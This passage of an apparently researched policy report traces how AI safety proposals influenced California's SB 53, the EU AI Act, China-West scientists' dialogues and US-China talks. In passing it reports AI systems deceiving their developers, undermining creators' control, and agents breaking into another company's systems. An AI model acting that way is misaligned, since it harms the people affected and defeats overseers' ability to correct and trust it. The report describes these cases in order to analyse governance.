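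Official documents explicitly link SB 53 to the report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations and quotes the report at length. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), names the working group in its findings and repeats several of the group's principles almost word for word. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says the law builds on the report. The report therefore passes all four tests.

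Newsom had an interest in crediting the report, since he had commissioned it and could use it to justify his veto. The report probably did more to make its ideas acceptable than to supply them. SB 1047 had already included safety protocols and whistleblower protection, and Wiener said in a press release that SB 53 turned companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. But any new bill needed Newsom's signature, and the report described what kind of regulation might satisfy him after he had rejected the last bill.

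The report's influence also had limits. The last round of amendments, which the committee says were meant to address opponents' concerns, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These changes took out much of the "verify" in "trust but verify". The law's fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although the report had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. Business groups quoted that passage against the bill and Anthropic cited the report in its favour, so both sides evidently thought the report carried weight with legislators. The three academics who led the report said only that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

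Dawn Song, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, was a senior adviser to the working group, and her co-authors Bengio and Hadfield reviewed the draft. But Bommasani and colleagues took their account of the risks mainly from the International AI Safety Report. The Assembly committee cites that report and the one-sentence statement on extinction, but not the *Science* paper. If the paper affected SB 53, it was probably through its authors' advice.

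### Where each recommendation stood in December 2026

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. No authority enforces the commitments companies made in Seoul.

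The *Science* paper came too late to shape the AI Act, whose text negotiators had agreed on in December 2023. Its first version appeared during the final weeks of negotiations, but by then the European Parliament had already proposed rules for general-purpose models. The paper more plausibly influenced the code of practice, because Bengio chaired the group that drafted the code's section on reducing risks, though his role is better evidence of one author's influence than of the paper's.

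| Recommendation | Adopted? | Can the paper be credited? |
|---|---|---|
| One third of AI research budgets for safety | Not at all | No |
| Well-funded oversight bodies | Partly: new bodies, modest budgets | No: several came first |
| Whistleblower protection | In law: California, EU | Doubtful: many others asked for it |
| Incident reporting | In law: California, EU; New York from 2027 | Doubtful: an established idea |
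| Registration of frontier systems | In law: EU; China for public services | No: the rules came first |
| Outside auditors' access | Voluntarily, at two leading developers; partly through the EU code | Possibly, but unproven |
| Safety cases | Partly, through the EU code and company policies | Possibly, for spreading the idea |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | Partly: general law, and new EU product rules | No |
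| Power to license or halt | Halting: in EU law. Licensing advanced development: not at all | No |
| Security against state hackers | Not at all as a legal requirement | No |
| If-then commitments | Voluntarily; partly binding in California | Slightly at most: the practice came first |

#### Money and institutions

The paper's most precise recommendation, to spend a third of research budgets on "safety and ethical use", has had the least effect. No government requires it, and companies do not publish accounts that would let outsiders check whether they follow it. The wording is also loose enough that a company could count a lot of ordinary product work toward the third. OpenAI came closest to such a promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, days before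 the *Science* paper appeared.

Governments have made more progress on oversight bodies. The Oxford release contrasted the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. Britain set up its AI safety unit with £100 million in 2023, before the first version of the paper. The EU has an AI Office, and New York is creating an office within its financial regulator.

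California's SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models, but SB 53 instead sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires and earthquakes. In Congress, five senators proposed a federal review office (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*), but the proposal has not become law.

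#### Information for governments

SB 53 protects employees who report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules. It covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so other employees who notice a danger have to rely on weaker general protections. The EU extends its existing whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act. The *Science* paper recommended such protection, but so did current and former employees of AI companies in a 2024 open letter, which Bommasani and colleagues cite. The employees' accounts of their own situation seem more likely to have influenced SB 53, which began with whistleblower protections.

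Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. The main kind of incident that counts without such harm is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, but most near misses with AI would go unreported under this law.

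New York's deadline, set by the RAISE Act, is 72 hours. The state legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as mirroring it. In September, Lima-Strong's *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025) suggested that the California law might become a template for other states if Congress did not override such laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after securing changes that brought it closer to California's law, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

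On registration, the AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the computing threshold. China has required the providers of many public chatbots to file with its internet regulator since August 2023. The United States dropped its reporting requirement in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which had made developers report their largest training runs. The senators' plan, according to AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, would have required developers to notify a federal body before training began.

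#### Outside checks and proof of safety

Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to give auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development, including to its inner workings. Late in 2026 two companies began to offer something similar without a law requiring it. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

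This arrangement is the closest in the table to what the paper asked for, but the resemblance is little evidence that the paper inspired it. Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, which suggests the idea may have come from bank supervision. The main difference is that bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers, while these evaluators are there because the companies agreed to have them. A clause in an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits. The law as passed only requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved in testing each new model. The EU code goes further and expects independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions.

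The code also asks developers to send the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, which is close to a safety case. Some companies use the term in their policies, and the California report recommended making safety cases more transparent. By 2024 other researchers were already adapting the method to AI. The *Science* paper may well have introduced safety cases to officials who do not read technical work, but none of the four tests confirms this.

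#### Liability and the power to stop

The paper proposes holding developers responsible for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. California instead fines large developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow their own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that maximum is 0.01% of revenue. The AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $300 million for the same company.

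Neither fine compensates victims. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but its new rules on defective products, which explicitly include software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. The Commission had proposed the product rules in 2022, a year before the first version of the paper.

No Western government licenses the development of advanced AI. The EU's power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market is the closest to a power to halt development, but it affects sales more than training, and a developer could keep using a withdrawn model internally. In the United States, a Senate bill that Congress has not passed would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, welcomes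 the bill and notes that it even contemplates nationalisation.

Security has received more attention than these measures, but the standards adopted are lower than the paper proposed. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft but sets no minimum level of protection. The EU code calls for protections that can withstand criminals and disloyal employees. Foreign intelligence services are much more capable, and defending against them would be expensive and would slow research, so companies have little reason to do it alone.

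#### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a specific safety measure if its AI shows a specific dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues intended such promises "to bridge the time until regulations are complete". In Seoul, companies agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

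SB 53 gives these promises some legal force. A large developer has to publish thresholds and precautions, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. But the company writes the rules and may change them, even to withdraw a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The argument has some force, but the *Science* paper makes the same argument for binding rules, since competition tempts every developer to cut corners. On this reading, the promises were weak because the regulation that should have replaced them never arrived.

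### Did the proposals break new ground?

TIME judged in October 2023 that the paper's recommendations were not new, since they closely matched the policies experts favoured most in a survey that May. The paper's references support this, as they include the survey, a June 2023 list of existing policy proposals from the Center for AI Safety, and *Frontier AI regulation*, a July 2023 article that Hadfield co-wrote. TIME was writing about the first version, but the main additions in *Science* also had precedents. Safety cases came from other industries, and tying rules to capabilities extends what Anthropic had already promised.

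This makes it very hard to credit the paper with any single law. A legislator who wanted incident reporting could have found the idea in a dozen places. Governments have also acted most on the familiar proposals, such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and least on the more distinctive ones, such as the one-third budget share and automatic triggers, which makes the paper's influence harder still to establish. This is probably partly because the familiar measures are easier for companies to carry out. A company can set up a reporting channel in weeks, but moving a third of its research budget would change what it builds.

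Russell presented the paper as an answer to governments that were already asking what to do, and it did not aim to be original. A minister choosing among many proposals may find it useful to know which ones three Turing Award winners and their Chinese and Western colleagues all support. If the paper had an effect, it was probably to make existing ideas safer for politicians to adopt. Only the officials themselves could confirm this, and those in California, who explained their reasons in some detail, credited the report their own governor had ordered.

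## Agreements between Chinese and Western scientists

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips.

Scientists in private track-two dialogues are less likely to talk past each other in this way. They read the same papers, and there is little point in asking for export controls to be lifted when nobody in the room can do it. They can also be franker than officials. An official who admitted that domestic AI models deceive their testers would embarrass national companies and perhaps help a rival, but a professor from the same country can report it as a research finding. Scientists can also meet when their governments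 are not talking. In the two years between the Geneva talks and the leaders' agreement in May 2026 to try again, scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met three times. But they cannot commit anyone to anything, so their agreements matter only if somebody with power adopts them.

### How an IDAIS meeting runs

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum has hosted later meetings with local partners, such as the Berggruen Institute in Venice and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the group's own account of its first four meetings, describes a fairly consistent format. In Beijing, the participants spent the first day discussing research agendas and possible regulation,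 then agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company chiefs. In Venice, they discussed early warning thresholds, safety institutes and ways to verify compliance, and a group of policymakers joined them the next day. One of the policymakers, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, also signed the Venice statement.

The London meeting took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. The participants drafted and signed their statement within those three days, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which prints the full text in both languages. The statement contains about a dozen sets of recommendations on two technical subjects, so someone presumably brought a draft to the meeting.

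Nineteen people signed the first statement, 24 signed in Beijing, and 32 signed in Shanghai. Only four of the first signatories had posts at Chinese institutions, while about half of those who signed in Beijing were based in China. The signatories include Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and two staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the government research institute that also sent people to Singapore. The accounts of the five meetings name no serving American official, an imbalance similar to Pugwash's.

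The English version of the London statement and its official Chinese translation differ in places. The English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This appears to be a mistake with no practical effect. The difference in a footnote defining "non-state actors" is more important. In English, the term covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while in Chinese it means actors whom no government has authorised. A private company that hacks on a government's behalf could be a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one. The US and Chinese governments have accused each other for years of using such hackers.

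### From red lines to hackers

| Meeting | Main danger | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated global research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Red lines that no developer may cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Risks that no country can contain alone | Emergency institutions, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
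| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people or escapes their control | Safety assurance, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Testing before release, access controls, stronger public defences |

The Ditchley statement was mainly a declaration that the two sides could agree at all. IDAIS dates the statement to 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, though the ITU dates the meeting to 18–20 October.

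The Beijing statement was far more specific. The signatories wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. They also wanted to prohibit systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The word "can" makes this list too broad. Any fluent language model can write a convincing lie, so a strict ban on systems capable of deception would cover most chatbots on the market.

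In Venice the scientists turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) describes safety as a public good, meaning something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it. If one country makes AI safer, its rivals benefit too, so each is tempted to leave the spending to others and all of them may spend too little. The statement asks states to keep their cooperation on safety separate from their competition, and to set up agreements and authorities to prepare for emergencies. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines such as Beijing's, and funders would pay for independent research on how to check the safety claims of companies and states. The text that Gardels introduces also suggests making access to markets depend on compliance with global standards.

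When the scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, they had a kind of evidence they had lacked in Beijing. They wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They again asked for red lines, but this time on actions that an AI system must never take, which avoids the problem with red lines based on what a system can do. The new red lines are harder to check, because a developer can test what a model is able to do before releasing it but can only estimate what it will do afterwards.

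The London statement deals mostly with people who misuse AI. It asks governments to protect hospitals, power grids and water systems, and to set thresholds of hacking ability above which developers must test a model and delay its release. The signatories want a "legal compact" for this because they do not trust voluntary promises alone. The statement also asks developers to give trusted defenders early access so that they can repair weaknesses first. On biology, it asks for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and for filters that remove dangerous knowledge from training data. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and developers cannot recall them afterward.

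The signatories also expected "non-state actors with minimal capacity" to gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Consensus texts rarely include predictions with deadlines. This one can be checked in April 2027, although "certain" doesn't specify which capabilities would count.

### Why terrorists and criminals are easier ground

Under an agreement on red lines for self-improving AI, each country would give up something that might bring it a decisive advantage. The two countries would give up much less by agreeing to keep hacking tools from criminals. Neither government wants a gang to shut down its hospitals, and neither has to limit its own armed forces to prevent it. The UN Panel's mandate makes a similar distinction by excluding military AI.

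The danger from hacking is also easier to demonstrate than loss of control, which a sceptical minister may dismiss as speculation, because police and insurers already deal with cybercrime. The statement ranks hacking as more urgent than biological threats, which it places on "a slower timeline".

The common ground is smaller than it looks, however. A government that tests whether a model can break into a power grid learns what criminals could do with it, but also what its own intelligence service could do, so neither side will want to share all of its results. The proposals on open-weight models would also affect the two countries unequally, because many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights while most of the top American ones do not. The two governments also do not always see the threat as shared. After meeting Chinese leaders in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary,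 Scott Bessent, described American technological leadership as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

By choosing an easier subject, the London signatories gave less attention to loss of control, which had been the main subject of the Shanghai meeting nine months earlier. They mention it only as one of the broader risks ahead.

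### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus avoids most of these difficulties because it does not ask governments to give anything up. It lists research problems that a Chinese laboratory can work on without waiting for an American one to agree to a limit.

The three research areas of the 2025 edition (risk assessment, development and control) form successive layers of protection. If testers miss a fault before release, monitoring may still detect it later.

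The 2026 update adds a fourth area, the resilience of society, which had been a smaller topic under control in the first edition. The change implies that some harmful uses will get through every technical safeguard, so it matters how quickly a hospital can restore its computers or a health service can detect an unusual infection. The addition also brings the agenda closer to the views of sceptics who emphasise resilience, such as Kapoor and his colleagues. Bengio and colleagues attribute the revision to a year in which developers made autonomous agents more capable and gave them more work, and misuse grew. A companion report covers agents separately, which is practical because that subject changes faster than those in the main text.

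The most useful idea for diplomacy in both editions is "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rivals can share while giving up little. Airlines compete for passengers but exchange information about near misses, because a crash frightens every airline's customers. Rivals in AI might likewise share methods for detecting dangerous capabilities or standards for reporting incidents. An American company that explains how it tests a model for help with bioweapons does not help a Chinese competitor build a better product, and may reduce the chance of a disaster that would hurt both.

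The idea of sharing safety research has limits, because such research sometimes makes products better. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers. It was meant to make systems follow people's wishes, but it also turned awkward text generators into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. A company cannot always tell in advance whether the safety research it shares will also improve products, and a government that worries about military AI will be even more cautious.

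Singapore is well placed to host these meetings. It has close ties to both the United States and China, and is too small to be a serious contender in the AI race. Its officials also knew the IDAIS scientists. Ong Chen Hui, of the government agency that runs the Singapore meetings, signed the Venice statement in September 2024, as did Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads the country's AI safety institute. The first Singapore meeting followed seven months later, so one track-two dialogue may well have helped produce the next. Singapore, as a small country, also benefits from a reputation as a place where rivals can talk. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an account from the Singaporean side, calls the meeting's result a significant international milestone.

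The meetings' stated purpose is to attract public and private money to safety research so that the research keeps up with AI's capabilities. It would be fair to judge them by that. To show that the meetings affected its spending, a funder would have to publish how much of its budget moved towards the listed priorities and how much it would have spent on them anyway.

### Traces in Chinese policy

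The tests of influence (timing, shared wording, citation and officials' testimony) are harder to apply in China than in California because drafts and committee analyses seldom become public there, but some evidence is available.

The strongest case of possible influence on policy is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities and research institutes that launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Five months earlier, the Venice signatories had asked states to support such institutes. Three prominent members of the network, Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan, signed in Venice, and the two local hosts of the 2025 IDAIS meeting also belong to it. But China had another motive, because other countries' institutes were already meeting as a group and a country without one risked being left out. The Carnegie Endowment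 concludes that Beijing's support probably comes mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions. It adds that Chinese leaders' immediate priority is economic growth through AI, so their motivation to deal with catastrophic risks may be limited. IDAIS could therefore have helped to shape CnAISDA even if it was not the reason the government wanted it.

It is less clear whether these agreements influenced China's official safety frameworks. In September 2024 China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists among its risks future AI that replicates itself and seeks power. Scientists had named both as red lines six months earlier, at a meeting in Beijing that senior officials attended. A second version of the framework, published in September 2025, gave more attention to loss of control. But both ideas had circulated in AI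 safety research for years, and such frameworks do not normally name their sources. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines, but this is weak evidence because it comes from the meeting's organisers, does not name the officials and records no commitment from them.

The IDAIS statement from Shanghai cannot have shaped China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, though earlier statements could have. China released the plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang opened, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. The conference began on 26 July 2025, one day after the IDAIS meeting in the same city ended, and officials must have finished the plan by then.

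The IDAIS scientists did not introduce the Chinese government to the phrase its leaders use most often, that AI must remain "under human control". The phrase resembles the language of IDAIS, but it was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023. According to the ITU's dates, the first IDAIS meeting began that same day. The scientists may have given the phrase more technical content since then.

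China has given AI governance a higher political priority. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote address at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand were among the guests, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The guest list suggests that Beijing wants to lead other countries on AI governance as well as manage risk.

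### Official talks between Washington and Beijing

After the Geneva meeting, the two governments next reached an agreement on AI in November 2024. In Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the talks lapsed afterwards.

After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI but gave no date. The United States had made no similar announcement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, and Trump's remarks suggested that the leaders had discussed little about AI except shared safety standards. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more positive, crediting the visit with a more pragmatic approach to AI.

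On September 20, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, which avoided the mismatch that had spoiled the Geneva talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the two countries' trade consultations, so trade officials were now handling a subject on which diplomats had failed.

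Four days later, Xi told Trump at the White House that their countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep the technology under human control, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) reports. By the end of the visit, the governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Chinese state media continued to use "artificial intelligence" for Xi's remarks and used "super intelligence" only for Trump's.

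Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the dialogue would also let the two countries share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such sharing would be the closest official match yet for the "areas of mutual interest" in the Singapore Consensus. Neither his account of the summit nor the Chinese one mentions it.

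Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This goes well beyond the nuclear pledge in Lima, if both sides understand it in the same way. But the Xinhua report on the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), mentions human control of AI only in general terms and does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Human involvement could mean that a commander weighs each target or approves a list in seconds. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

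The timing suggests that the scientists may have played a part. In April 2026 the London signatories asked the United States and China by name to recognise a common threat and share information about it, and by September the two governments were discussing joint action against misuse and a channel for incidents. However, no official account credits the scientists, and there is a simpler explanation. In July AI agents had broken into another company's systems, which would have worried both governments without any statement from scientists. The most plausible contribution of IDAIS and the Singapore meetings is that, by the time the politicians were ready, people on both sides had already worked out which topics would not immediately lead to an argument about chips, though such help is rarely documented.

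The incident channel still needs a definition of an incident. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests one that includes the theft of a model, a harmful autonomous cyberattack, a failure of biological safeguards and a significant loss of control. Companies would report incidents within about 72 hours. It argues that states nearly always start with narrow instruments like this and only later, if ever, negotiate a general regime. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. An official who receives an alarming message on a line never used before may reasonably wonder whether it is a trick.

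### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that few people are involved. Six people signed all of the first four IDAIS statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum. The conveners, who were already worried about advanced AI when they began, choose the guests. The head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice and Shanghai, but nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed any of the four. The scientists' priorities also differ from those of most governments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that consultations before an international meeting on AI in summer 2026 drew more than 1,500 submissions, and that governments were the only group to put building technical capacity first.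 Most other groups put safety first.

The lack of a representative sample is not a serious flaw in IDAIS, because it does not claim to measure expert opinion. Its role is to carry ideas between two governments, and ministers would not meet a representative sample of scientists. A stronger objection is that its access is mostly to the Chinese side. The published accounts show the scientists briefing senior officials in China but none in Washington.

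The complaint that the statements lack verification is harder to answer. In March 2024 the signatories wanted to prohibit AI that deceives its creators or enables cyberattacks. In July 2025 many of the same people wrote that some systems were already undermining their creators' control. In April 2026 they wrote that frontier systems could carry out offensive hacking that once took specialists weeks. By the signatories' own account, developers had reached at least two of the red lines. The developers faced no consequences, since nobody was responsible for checking and no penalty existed.

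The scientists recognised this gap. In Venice they asked for research on verification, and in Shanghai they asked for "verifiable" red lines. Some agreements need less verification than others. If one country fails to report an AI-enabled attack that spreads abroad, its neighbours will probably find out. A training run is much easier to hide, so a limit on development would need inspectors or some technical means of monitoring chips, and neither government has accepted either.

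Governments clearly also use the talks for their own ends. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who value safety talks because they reveal China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese negotiators have used them to seek relief from chip controls, and the Carnegie Endowment warns Washington against trading "chips for safety". Carnegie also thinks a lot has changed since 2024, because China now invests more in safety research. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips remained unsettled after the Shenzhen summit. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes deep mistrust even among people who see room for cooperation on cybersecurity.

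Scientists who attend such meetings should assume that somebody will use what they say. A Chinese researcher who describes a flaw in a domestic model, or an American who explains a testing method, may be helping the other country's intelligence service as well as improving safety. They therefore have reason to be careful about what they share, and the emphasis on "mutual interest" in Singapore partly addresses this. An agreement can still be useful when its parties have selfish motives. Soviet leaders had their own reasons for signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it limited missile defences for thirty years.

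## Public calls with many signatories and what governments did next

Track-two meetings reach a small number of officials in private. Organisers of public calls want a wider audience, so they write a short statement, ask famous people to sign it and release it when politicians and reporters are already paying attention.

A short text gives people fewer reasons to refuse to sign. The extinction statement of May 2023 has 22 words and the superintelligence statement of October 2025 has 30. Well-known names come first because most news reports mention only a few. The Center for AI Safety's list for the extinction statement opens with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Organisers also choose when to publish. The pause letter of March 2023 is dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared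 in September 2025, when world leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly.

The Center for AI Safety said it wanted to create "common knowledge", which exists when people share a belief, know that others share it, and know that the others know this too. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 engineers privately want it to slow down. Each would say so only if they thought at least 30 colleagues agreed, but each guesses that only ten do, so all 60 stay silent. If a list of their names appears, all 60 can speak, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, gave this as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. He said that people in China, the United States and the various companies can start to coordinate once they see that the others also want to slow down.

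### What brevity costs

| Call | Demand | Who must act | Deadline | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI developers, or governments if they refuse | Immediately | "Verifiable", with no method |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Nobody named | None | Not mentioned |
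| Red Lines call, September 2025 | An international agreement on red lines | Governments | End of 2026 | "Robust enforcement", with no method |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit development until two conditions are met | Nobody named | None | Not mentioned |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | A treaty on AI in nuclear systems, a coordinated slowdown and much else | Governments, companies, international bodies | None | Shared verification and evaluations, without details |
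| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Support work on tools for pacing automated AI development | The US government | None | Left to the future tools |

These gaps let other people fill in the policy. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders quoted both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used *Pacing the Frontier* as the starting point for more than 20 recommendations, including that Congress should make sure companies can build data centres in America. Neither proposal contradicts the calls it cites, because none of the three mentions data centres.

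### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter had more than 1,000 signatories in its first days, including Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 30,000. The letter specified the length of the pause but gave no measure for "more powerful than GPT-4".

No major developer paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not then training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he said lacked technical nuance.

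The clearest official reply to the pause letter came from about a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act. In an open letter on 17 April 2023, they rejected some of the pause letter's more alarmist statements but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They did not endorse the pause, but they promised rules for very powerful AI within the Act and asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit. Britain hosted such a summit that November. The Parliament added rules for the models behind chatbots, but its members were already negotiating over these models before the pause letter appeared. The pause letter may have made the subject more urgent for them.

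Some critics suspected the signatories' motives. Musk had registered a new AI company in Nevada about two weeks before the letter's date, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. That is a fair reason to discount Musk's signature, but not Bengio's or Russell's.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked the first hundred signatories why they had signed. Relatively few of those who answered feared that AI would soon threaten humanity itself. Many did not expect a six-month pause to happen, or to achieve much if it did. They signed because they thought that companies were moving too fast and that governments and the public should pay attention. Those who replied may differ from those who did not, but their answers suggest that much of the support was for the letter's general direction rather than its one specific demand. If so,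 the European reply gave many signatories what they wanted.

Three years later, Sanders quoted the demand at length in his bill on data centres. The bill would lift its moratorium only after Congress passed laws requiring federal review of AI products before release, protecting workers from displacement and keeping data centres from raising household electricity bills. Sanders was therefore using the letter's authority to support a programme that many signatories never considered.

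### The extinction statement

The extinction statement was easier for governments to welcome because it contained no specific demands. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at it "very carefully", and about a week later he announced the Bletchley summit. He had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out, so it was at most one influence among several. In her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, von der Leyen quoted the one-sentence statement in full, which is the best-documented case of a leader repeating a call's wording. She then proposed an expert panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, an idea that was not in the statement.

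The statement's list of signatories may have had a slower effect. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar signed the statement the year before Governor Newsom asked him to help lead California's working group on frontier AI. Signing made the views he already held easy for others to find.
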